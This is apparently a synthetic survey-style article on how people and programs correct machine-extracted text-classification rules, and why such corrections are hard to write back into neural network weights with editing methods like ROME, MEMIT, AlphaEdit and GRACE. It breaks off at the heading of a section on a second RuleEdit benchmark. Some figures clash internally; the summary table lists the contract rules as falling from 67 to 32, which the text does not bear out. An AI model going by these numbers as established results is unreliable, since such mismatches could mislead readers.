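RuleChef's rules did better than prompting a language model to mark codes, dates and quantities. For passages whose type depends on meaning, prompting had higher F1, but the rules had higher precision. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per text, compared with about 1,500 milliseconds for prompting. Learning them took fewer than 20 model calls and about 12 minutes.

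A fine-tuned model did better than the rules. On the benchmark's official test of 127 complete decisions, 22 RuleChef rules had a precision of 73.8% and found 71.9% of the marked information. Longformer, a neural network that other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,013 complete decisions, had a precision of 83.6% and found 91.9%. An off-the-shelf network without this fine-tuning found 90.6%, but its precision was only 44.1%. The comparison with Longformer is somewhat unfair to the rules, which RuleChef had learned from 1,000 short passages. Still, anonymising the decisions with these rules would leave more than a quarter of the marked information in place.

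### An hour of editing without the data

Ten years before RuleChef, experts in *SnapToGrid* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, 2016) edited rules that came from a trained model. The model was a pair of logistic regression classifiers, which add up weighted properties of a sentence, rather than a neural network. The classifiers were used to find events in biomedical abstracts, such as the phosphorylation of a protein (the attachment of a phosphate group).

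The researchers turned each property into a rule and each weight into a whole number of votes. They sorted the weights into bins of equal width

$$h = \frac{3.5\,\sigma}{n^{1/3}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and *n* is their number. A rule whose weight falls into the second bin below zero casts two votes against a label. Whole votes are easier to read and change than weights with many decimals, but rounding loses information. F1 fell from 35.72% to 32.57%.

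Two doctoral students in linguistics then had one hour to improve the 10,926 rules. They knew the rule language and had a general idea of the task, but they were not allowed to see any of the data. They mostly sampled rules at random and looked for mistakes that recurred. Many of their changes applied to whole groups of rules:

- They replaced the names of particular proteins, such as MEK, with the category "protein".
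- They made the rules treat "phosphorylation of MEK" and "phosphorylation of the MEK protein" alike.
- They allowed for common errors of the program that analyses the grammar of each sentence.
- They merged similar rules and removed trigger rules that matched almost anything, which left 8,868 rules.

F1 rose to 34.84%. Recall rose from 21.97% to 26.27%, but precision fell from 62.98% to 51.71%. All of the gain came from regulation events, in which a protein or another event promotes or inhibits something. F1 on these events rose from 14.97% to 18.86%, while the combined score for the other event types stayed at about 48.5%.

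The students recovered a little over two thirds of the performance lost in the conversion, but the edited rules still weren't worth switching to for accuracy alone, by the break-even reasoning described earlier. The gap is larger against the full classifiers, which reached 40.30% by also using features that the rule language could not express, such as word counts. Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to the students' limited knowledge of the task and the ban on looking at data. A few example sentences would probably have shown the students which of their generalisations went too far.

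### Editing rules with examples at hand

Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) gave their experts the examples that the linguistics students lacked. Their paper, *HEIDL*, studied rules for finding sentences in purchasing contracts that concern communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". A neural method had learned 188 rules from 28,174 labelled sentences in IBM's own contracts. Each rule had a weight and combined conditions, such as the tense of the verb or its presence in a certain word list.

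Four data scientists at IBM used a tool that showed each rule's precision and recall, along with up to four correct and four incorrect matches. They could add or remove conditions and immediately see the effect on the training sentences. They had to build a short, unweighted list of rules that would select a sentence if any rule matched. Each spent about 30 minutes and ended up with five to eight rules.

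Yang and colleagues tested the lists on 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts. The lists averaged an F1 of 32% individually and scored 55% combined. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, scored 44% after training on the same sentences, and the best individual rules, chosen automatically, scored 41%. The researchers conclude that people's expertise makes the rules work better on new contracts. The short lists are much easier to read, but the original 188 weighted rules scored 67%, 12 points more than the four lists combined.

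A companion paper about the same task gives the individual results. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, also from 2019, Yang and colleagues call the tool RulesLearner. The paper seems to describe the same four sessions, since the scores have the same average. One person reached 55%, another 39% and a third 11%, which puts the fourth at about 23%. Combining lists therefore added nothing to the best person's score. Three of the four possible groups of three also scored 55%, and the remaining one scored 42%. (The paper also states that the experts beat the LSTM by 35.58% to 43.72%, but these figures are the LSTM's own F1 scores at different sizes.)

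Two more engineers wrote rules from scratch with the same interface. The first, whose experience was similar to the other four's, scored 22%. The second, who had written such rules for more than ten years, scored 56%. Starting from machine-made rules may have helped one participant match this expert, but each comparison group had only one person, so differences in skill could fully explain the results.

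The participant with 11% had seen her rules score 78% on the training sentences. She later said that she had never worked on the communication category. The tool measured every edit on the sentences from which the method had learned the rules, all of them from IBM contracts, so she had no warning that the rules would fail elsewhere. RuleChef's development set guards against part of this problem, because it is kept from the model that writes the patterns. But a development set drawn entirely from the same source as the training texts still can't show whether the rules will fail on texts from other sources.

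### Approving rules instead of editing them

Accepting or rejecting a finished rule takes less skill than rewriting it. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compares this with the usual approach of having an expert label texts one by one. The system picks a text for the expert to label and proposes rules that would give the same label to many similar texts. For a news story about India's prime minister, the proposals included "prime minister" and "international" as signs of world news. The expert should accept "prime minister" and reject "international", which also appears in business news. The system then uses the accepted rules to label a large collection of texts and trains a classifier on them.

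With 50 labels and 50 verdicts on rules, the classifier reached an average F1 of 82.8% on six datasets, compared with 76.1% with 100 labels and no rules. On average, judging a rule could take about five times as long as labeling an example before the advantage disappeared. This limit ranged from twice as long for sorting questions by type to nine times as long for Yelp reviews.

However, a program played the expert. It accepted a rule if the rule was right on a large enough share of the texts it covered, judged by correct labels hidden from the rest of the system. Karamanolakis and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a study with real experts would have been too expensive. A person reading a rule has to guess how precise it is, so 82.8% is probably close to the best that approval could achieve in this setting.

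Misjudging a rule's precision would also do the most damage. Karamanolakis and colleagues trained classifiers with more than 1,000 combinations of rules and methods on each of six datasets. On all six, the precision of the rules predicted the classifier's F1 better than the share of texts they covered. A reviewer in doubt about a rule should therefore lean towards rejecting it, at least when a classifier will learn from the rules and can label the texts they don't cover.

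### Revising rules without correct answers

People often have no correct labels to check a rule against, so they judge it by whether its results look right. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, tested how well this works. Twenty people, most of them graduate students, wrote plain-language rules for sorting tweets about COVID-19 into five grades from very negative to very positive. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, applied the rules to a sample of tweets. After looking at the results, the participants revised their rules or added examples and tried again, at least four times. At the end, each participant labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers used these labels to score every version of that person's rules.

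After four revisions, nine participants' rules were more accurate than at the start, ten participants' rules were less accurate, and one participant's score was unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%, or about half a tweet out of 50. Participants still rated the tool 6.4 out of 7 on average for helping them improve their instructions.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about how positive a tweet is, and they may change their minds as they read more tweets. The hand labels reflect each person's view at the end of the session, so an unusual opinion doesn't count against anyone. Noise is a bigger concern because one tweet changes a participant's accuracy by two points, so some of the apparent gains and losses are probably luck.

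Six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Seeing the model's explanations for its labels did not seem to help, as only two of the eight people who saw them improved, compared with seven of the twelve who didn't. Those with explanations also changed their rules less, and their final labels were more alike, which suggests that reading the explanations led people to accept the model's view. The groups were small and started from different levels, so these comparisons are only suggestive. He and colleagues recommend that people label 50 to 100 texts by hand before they start revising.

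### Automatic repair from a few labelled texts

If a person is going to label 100 texts anyway, a computer can use the labelled texts to repair the rules directly. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called RuleCleaner that does this. It repairs labelling functions, which are small programs that look for certain words in a text and either give it a label or abstain. A separate method then combines the functions' outputs into one label per text.

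One function for product reviews answers "positive" whenever a review contains "star" or "stars". It is right about "five stars" and wrong about "one star". RuleCleaner first works out which answers on the labelled texts need to change. Let $r_j(x_i)$ be the answer of function *j* on text *i* before the repair and $r'_j(x_i)$ the answer after it. RuleCleaner looks for the smallest number of changes,

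$$\min \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\left[r'_j(x_i) \neq r_j(x_i)\right]$$

subject to three requirements. Enough functions must answer on each text, a large enough share of those answers must be right, and each function must be right often enough across the texts. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold of about 70% for all three. If five functions answer on a text, for example, at least four must be right.

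RuleCleaner then adds conditions to each function until the function gives the required answers, choosing at every step the word that best separates texts with different labels. In the star function, it added a check for the word "one" that changes the answer to "negative". This works for "one star", but the repaired function would presumably also mark "five stars, one of the best" as negative. A person would more likely have checked for the phrase "one star".

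With up to 150 labelled texts, the repairs raised accuracy on eight of nine datasets. The size of the gain depended heavily on the method used to combine the functions' answers. Average accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.3% with a method called MeTaL, but only from 68.5% to 69.0% with a simple majority vote. Switching from MeTaL to a majority vote would therefore have raised average accuracy almost as much as repairing the functions did.

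The repaired functions also become harder to read. With 20 labelled texts, the average repaired function for sorting news stories had about 16 conditions and labels, and with 40 texts it had 28. Prompting GPT-4o to label the texts directly was more accurate than the repaired functions on six of seven datasets, though it cost $254 in fees.

### When corrections paid

The table lists the main results. The first four rows give F1 in per cent and the others give accuracy, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

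| Rules | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities in court decisions | One sentence, applied by a language model | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Persons in court decisions | One sentence, applied by a language model | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Biomedical events | Two students, one hour | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Contract sentences | Four data scientists, half an hour each (average) | 67 | 32 |
| Grades for tweets | Twenty people, four revisions (average) | 54.2 | 55.3 |
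| Labelling functions, majority vote | Automatic | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Labelling functions, MeTaL | Automatic | 53.8 | 69.3 |

Hand corrections helped most when one fault caused many errors and the rule's notation could express the exception. Both conditions held for the case numbers. They held partly for the biomedical edits, because one change could apply to hundreds of rules, but without examples the students could not tell where a change went too far. Neither held for sentiment, where no single exception accounts for most of the disagreements about how positive a tweet is.

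Large gains also tend to start from low scores. A rule with an F1 of 5.7% is easy to improve, and deleting it might also have been reasonable. The contract rules already worked well as a weighted set, so the data scientists could do much more harm than good by cutting them down.

Correct answers that the editor hasn't seen also seem necessary. In RuleChef, they determined whether changes helped or did harm, and the contract study shows what can happen without them. But collecting them takes time that people could spend on other work, such as labelling training data for a classifier. Only the study with the simulated expert compared these uses of time, so it remains unclear whether an hour of correcting rules is more useful than an hour of labelling.

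These trials also did not measure what people gain by correcting rules extracted from a neural language model. Most of the rules did not come from a trained model. The biomedical rules did, but from a logistic regression whose properties were already readable. RuleChef learned the court rules from annotators' labels. In the bank test, it learned rules from a language model's answers, but Kovács and colleagues report no corrections to those rules.

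## Why a change to a rule does not carry over to the weights by itself

Every correction in those trials changed rules and left neural networks unchanged. If the model itself still answers users, someone also has to find new weights that make it behave like the corrected rule, and the rule doesn't contain them. Finding them is hard mainly because a change made for one input also affects others, many sets of weights fit the same rule, a model may have several ways to produce one behaviour, and readable rules leave out most of what the network computes.

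### How a change leaks

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers *k*, by a table of weights *W* to get an output *Wk*. Suppose the output for one particular input should be *v* instead. Many changes to *W* would achieve this. The smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes, gives

$$W_{new} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying this by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. For any other input *k′*, the output shifts by

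$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k}$$

where $k \cdot k'$ is the dot product (multiply matching numbers and add up the results). The shift is zero only if the dot product is zero, which means that the two inputs are perpendicular. For *k* = (1, 0) and *k′* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 and $k \cdot k$ is 1, so 60% of the change leaks.

In an example with invented numbers, a layer has weights −1 and 0.25 and one output, which is positive for complaints and negative for praise. The sarcastic headline "great, another delay" reaches the layer as (1, 0) and scores −1, so the layer classifies it as praise. The smallest change to the weights that raises this score to 1 makes them 1 and 0.25. But the sincere headline "great, another medal" reaches the layer as (0.6, 0.8), and the change raises its score from −0.4 to 0.8, so the layer now classifies it as a complaint.

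Leaks can also be useful. The model's output for "Wonderful, another delay" should change too, and the edit reaches it only because this input overlaps with the edited one. But the overlap determines how far an edit spreads, and it rarely matches the set of inputs that the corrected rule covers.

### Why overlaps are common

A list of *m* numbers has room for only *m* directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and networks seem to need more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is a subtype of distributed representation (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026).

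A single number *h* can even represent two features, if *h* is the strength of the first minus the strength of the second. A positive *h* then indicates the first feature, and a negative *h* indicates the second. This works as long as the two rarely occur together. If they occur with strengths 3 and 2, *h* is 1, and the second feature seems to be absent.

With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound. Among $\nu$ directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product (ignoring its sign) of at least

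$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token, and Friedman and colleagues used 24,576 features with it, which gives a bound of about 0.036. A leak of 3.6% is harmless on its own, but a hundred edits that each leaked that much into the same fact would add up to 360% of a typical edit if they all pushed the same way, and around 36% if they pushed in random directions.

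Real language models do store information in this overlapping way. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between facts, using the formula for how common editing methods let an edit to one fact affect others. They found overlap in every layer of every model they examined, but less in larger models. Most pairs of facts hardly overlapped, while a few overlapped a lot. An edit should therefore leave most other facts almost unchanged and shift a few considerably.

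The best reply to the interference argument is that a shift matters only if it changes an answer. Shi and colleagues explain that later steps in a network can suppress small amounts of interference if few features are active at once. This explanation covers the many small cases of interference but not the few large ones.

### How editors contain the leak

Editing methods for language models mostly target the feed-forward step of a layer, which processes each token separately after the attention heads have done their work. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the smallest change with one that takes ordinary inputs into account. It adds up $kk^\top$ over a large sample of text, which gives a matrix *C*. The share that leaks is then

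$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

This equals the simple formula if *C* is the identity matrix. In the headline example, if the sample contains ten inputs like the medal headline and one each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the leak into the medal headline drops from 60% to 8%.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, handles many edits at once by looking for the weight change Δ that minimises

$$\|\Delta K_1 - E\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

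Here $K_1$ holds the inputs to edit, *E* the changes we want in their outputs, and $K_0$ the inputs to protect. A larger λ protects the inputs in $K_0$ more but makes the edit less exact. A third method, AlphaEdit, first removes from each edited input the directions that the protected inputs use (a null-space projection), so the edit can't affect the protected inputs.

The table shows the scores in the headline example, with a third headline whose input to the layer is (0, 1). The weighted change follows ROME, and the projected change leaves the medal headline's score unchanged.

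| Headline | Right answer | Before | Smallest change | Weighted change | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great, another delay | Above 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Great, another medal | Below 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.24 | −0.4 |
| Another train cancelled | Above 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.05 | −1.25 |

Changing the weights to get the medal headline right makes the layer get the third one wrong. No pair of weights gets all three right, because the first and third headlines need both weights to be above zero, and then the medal headline also scores above zero. The layer would need another dimension to handle all three correctly.

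A similar limit applies to real layers, even though they have thousands of dimensions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that ordinary text typically uses every direction at least a little, so no direction is completely free. AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as if they were free. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, its leaks kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. Their editor combines AlphaEdit's projection with MEMIT's penalty and also protects all earlier edits. It still worked after 10,000 edits, when most others had failed.

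A later re-test, *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AlphaEdit's projection had little effect. The default setting removes only a few dozen directions, and switching the projection off hardly changed the results, which depended instead on a general penalty on large weight changes. When more directions were removed, the model kept more of the answers that the edits should not have touched, but far fewer edits succeeded. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains why edits fail in this way. If an edited input lies partly in the protected directions, the projection also removes that part of the edit.

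Model-editing methods can change thousands of individual facts with only small unintended effects on other outputs. Correcting a rule is harder because a rule usually covers many inputs, and each of them overlaps with other inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

### Many weight changes fit one corrected rule

Even without leaks, the corrected rule wouldn't determine the new weights. In the headline example, a score of 1 for (1, 0) fixes the first weight at 1 but doesn't constrain the second. The medal headline scores −1 if the second weight is −2 and 2.2 if it is 2, and both edits satisfy the correction exactly.

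The weights of a real model are much less constrained. Specifying the exact output of one of J-Miner's classifiers on 600 held-out texts would give 600 conditions for 800 million unknowns. The same problem arises in ordinary training, without any rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how such training can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data.

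Several explanations can fit even a network's internal workings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed whether exactly one of A and B was on. Many of its sub-networks reproduced the answers without error, and two different algorithms matched its internal states perfectly. The choice between such algorithms matters when editing a rule. "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" always give the same answer, but someone who wants "yes" when both inputs are on would delete a condition from the first and add one to the second. These edits could require changes to different parts of the network.

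Larger networks vary as well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were always right, but ten needed only two units to carry the answer, 19 needed three and one needed four.

He, Wu and colleagues also give the best reply, that experiments inside a network can settle questions that can't be settled from its answers alone. They copied the activations of a few components from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output switched accordingly. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, this confirmed 220 of 223 claims about the inner workings, with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. But showing that three attention heads are enough to switch the output doesn't rule out other sets of heads, or show which of the many possible weight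 changes would leave everything else intact.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more modest standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the network and help people control it. By that standard, an editor needs only a change that works, even if other changes would work too. This is reasonable, but whether a change works depends on the tests, which have to include inputs the rule doesn't apply to as well as those it does.

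### More than one path to the same answer

Even if someone finds the part of the network that produces a behaviour, changing it may have little effect because other parts make up for the change.

The standard example is a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points higher than "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had described the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers.

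Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part while the network is intact. They instead measure how much each head matters before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads that matter more afterwards. With this method, a real backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network.

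Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found redundancy without removing anything first. They extracted two sub-networks from GPT-2 that each solved the same name task on its own with 100% accuracy. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96. But when Chen and colleagues removed one sub-network and kept everything else, accuracy was about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so one may not take over if the other fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports circuits that look different but do the same job, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. For an editor, this means that a circuit found by one search is one of several possible descriptions.

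The strongest evidence against treating redundancy as a hidden danger comes from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). In this account, most apparent backups counteract the main component all the time, and do so less when it weakens, rather than switching on after damage. Suppose a neuron adds 4 points to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 1 (invented numbers). Removing the neuron takes away its 4 points but also ends the counterweight's subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

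They tested this on true/false judgements in four language models. They weakened the main neurons step by step and found that a straight line described the response:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they carry the opposite answer. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at other strengths with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. The network's weights alone also gave a fair estimate of each slope's steepness.

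An editor could therefore estimate the compensation beforehand and make a larger change. But the linear relationship holds only for activations within the normal range, and an edit strong enough to overcome several sources of compensation might push them outside that range.

### A program larger than the network

An exact program for a transformer would avoid some of these problems because it would show every path. But the exponential growth that made Huang and colleagues prune their programs is far more extreme in a language model. A layer with *H* attention heads multiplies the number of variables by *H* + 1, because each head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the feed-forward step then adds one more. With 12 heads per layer, 2 variables become 27 after one layer and 352 after two. After 12 layers, the size of GPT-2 small, there would be about 49 trillion, or hundreds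 of thousands for each weight.

Lines of the program can also share weights. A first-layer head's four comparisons of tokens and positions all use the same two weight matrices. A person can rewrite one comparison in the program and leave the other three alone, but changing the matrices to match will usually change all four. Some edited programs therefore can't be implemented by any setting of the original network's weights. A compiler could build a new, possibly larger transformer for the edited program, but that would be a different model.

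Pruning could also remove dormant backups, since they barely affect the intact network's answers. The readable program might then omit the parts that take over when someone applies an edit of the program to the network's weights.

An editor rarely needs the whole program. A short program that closely matches the network may be enough to show which operation is at fault, but it is not enough to calculate the new weights.

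### Does finding a behaviour show where to edit it?

Many researchers have assumed that the best place to edit a model is where it stores the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. For example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 92.3% to 0.1%. The layers whose restoration most raises the probability of the right answer presumably store the fact.

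They then used ROME to overwrite the facts at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located there.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for location to predict. But they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

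*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, Wang and Veitch selected the 16 whose activations best separated true from false answers. A simple edit worked much better at those heads than at 16 random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of these edits matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model. A successful edit therefore shows that part of a model can control a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is located there.

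Other evidence gives location more weight. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off selected attention heads can remove particular abilities. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got better results on mathematical and physical rules by editing the layers identified by tracing. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) instead proposes editing the components that produce the unwanted output while the model is running.

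These results can all be true, because switching off an ability is a different task from adding a new fact. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research has used single facts, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to other kinds of knowledge. For now, someone who thinks they know where a faulty rule is stored should still try the edit at other layers and compare the results.

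### Less overlap, or new training data

One way around these obstacles is to train models that are easier to edit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept most weights at zero and got circuits about 16 times smaller, but they expect such models to be too inefficient ever to match the most capable ones. Overlap between features also seems to be useful. Liu, Liu and Gore trained small artificial networks and found that those with more superposition made smaller errors at the same width. Widening a layer reduces overlap slowly, since the squared overlap is inversely proportional to the width and a layer has to be four times as wide to halve the overlap.

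The other way is to change the training data and retrain the model, as Lee and colleagues did with their small programs. Fully retraining a large model costs too much to repeat for each correction. Fine-tuning is cheaper but can be crude. In Yang and colleagues' editing tests on Llama 3, fine-tuning succeeded on 65.0% of the edits and scored 41.6% on facts that should have stayed the same, while AlphaEdit scored 99.8% and 73.3%. On Olmo 3, fine-tuning succeeded on 95.2% of the edits but still did much worse than AlphaEdit on the unrelated facts.

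Training's advantage over a direct weight edit is that it can use far more examples. The corrected rule can label any number of new texts, and each label narrows the range of weights that fit. But the labels would also include the rule's own errors, and a model trained on them would learn some of those errors. It would be safer to use the rule's label only where the correction changed it, and to keep the original model's answer everywhere else.

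## Rule changes written directly into the weights

Most weight-editing methods are meant to change single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, but a rule has to hold for inputs not listed in the edit. Several teams have tested whether these methods can change whole rules, mostly on open models with six to eight billion weights.

Wang and colleagues, for example, tried to change how models calculate the geometric mean of two numbers, which is the square root of their product, √(ab). For 16 and 9, it is 12. Their edit changes the rule to √(a+b), which gives 5. The new rule is deliberately wrong, so a model that answers 5 is unlikely to have learned that from its training text and almost certainly got it from the edit.

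### Three methods for editing facts

ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport of" and "basketball". It treats a layer's feed-forward step as a memory, in which the input *k* (the key) identifies the subject and the output *Wk* (the value) encodes the information stored about that subject.

To find out which layers do the recalling, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, the test described earlier, which hides the subject with noise and then restores original activations. The effect of restoring layer *l* is the gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

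$$r_l = p(y \mid \text{noise, layer } l \text{ restored}) - p(y \mid \text{noise})$$

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports a test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points.

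The edit itself has three steps. ROME first computes the key by putting 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averaging the layer's inputs at its last token. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. Finally it changes the weights to

$$W_{new} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

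where *C* is the matrix of ordinary inputs introduced earlier. The layer now returns exactly *v* for the key *k*. The key depends only on the subject and not on the question, which matters for rules because one subject can have several forms of the same rule.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads each over a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Each layer therefore contributes about equally, and later layers can correct for errors in earlier ones.

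After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME inserted the facts one after another, the rates were only 21.0% and 19.6%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), leaves the model's weights alone and adds a lookup table to one layer. Each entry holds an activation from an input that the model got wrong, a replacement output, and a radius. If a new input's activation falls within that radius of the stored activation, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored one. When the model makes another mistake, GRACE adds an entry if the activation is far from all existing entries. If the activation is close to an entry with the same correct answer, GRACE widens that entry's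 radius. If the correct answers differ, it splits the region between the two answers.

### What the tests measure

The table shows the five usual measures, with the altered geometric mean as the example.

| Measure | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The same prompt that the editor used | √(a+b) |
| Generalization | The same question in other words | √(a+b) |
| Locality | An unrelated question, such as the area of a circle | πr², as before |
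| Instance portability | The geometric mean of two new numbers, such as 12 and 13 | √25 = 5 |
| Rule understanding | The rule as a formula, as a description and as a worked instance | All three follow the new rule |

Reliability is the easiest to achieve because the editor optimises for the same prompt used in the test. Someone who corrects a rule wants the right answer on inputs that were not part of the edit, and instance portability comes closest to measuring this. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a comparable test for facts. A language model grades answers from 0 to 5 on whether they reason from the new fact, and any answer that returns to the old fact scores 0.

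### The first RuleEdit: laws, medicines and dates

Two unrelated benchmarks are called RuleEdit. The older one, *RuleEdit* by Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025), tests whether editing a general rule also changes the model's answers in cases that follow from it. For example, one rule sets a six-month licence suspension and a $1,000 fine for driving with a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80%. After the edit, the model should give that penalty for a driver with 0.56%.

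The rules cover law, medicine and history. For the legal part, GPT-4o-mini wrote three rules and ten accompanying cases for each of 16,000 laws, before quality checks. The medical part tests whether a substance takes on the properties of its class, and the historical part involves reasoning about dates. A balanced mixture of the three has 9,450 rules and 90,675 cases. The measures are reliability, generalization and portability (here, the score on the cases), but not locality. Each score is a token-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the right one, so a partly right answer gets some credit.

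Zhou and colleagues held back a tenth of the data for testing and edited the rules into LLaMA-2-7B one after another. The table shows portability on the mixture, in per cent, after different numbers of rules had been edited in. RTE is their method, MEND is a small network that learns to turn a mistake into a weight change, and LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning.

| Method | 3 rules | 10 rules | 100 rules | All test rules |
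|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.3 | 45.4 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 24.4 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| GRACE | 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 8.1 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| RTE | 68.7 | 57.7 | 44.3 | 39.3 |

ROME did best after three rules. This suggests that a method for editing single facts can sometimes write a rule that carries over to new cases, though three rules is a tiny sample, and ROME scored only 5.9% at the same point on the purely legal set. But after ROME had written all the test rules, its reliability was down to 0.5%, and the model produced repeated or meaningless tokens.

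GRACE kept a reliability of 85.8% to the end because its entries have little effect on one another. But a case such as the driver with 0.56% probably falls outside the radius of the rule's entry, in which case the model answers as if it had never been edited.

RTE leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate network compresses each rule into a set of vectors and stores them in a "RuleBank". For each question, a second network combines the relevant vectors and adds them to the inputs of the model's attention heads. Without these vectors, RTE is equivalent to the original model, and Zhou and colleagues measured its portability at 3.95%. RTE's advantage therefore comes entirely from the stored rules, and ROME's final score was worse than the unedited model's.

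RTE had one advantage over ROME in this comparison, because it was trained on other rules and their cases. Unlike a weight edit, it also needs a RuleBank that grows with every rule. RTE's result is still encouraging for someone with a corrected rule, but the method is closer to running the rule beside the model than to changing the model.

### The second RuleEdit: one rule in three forms

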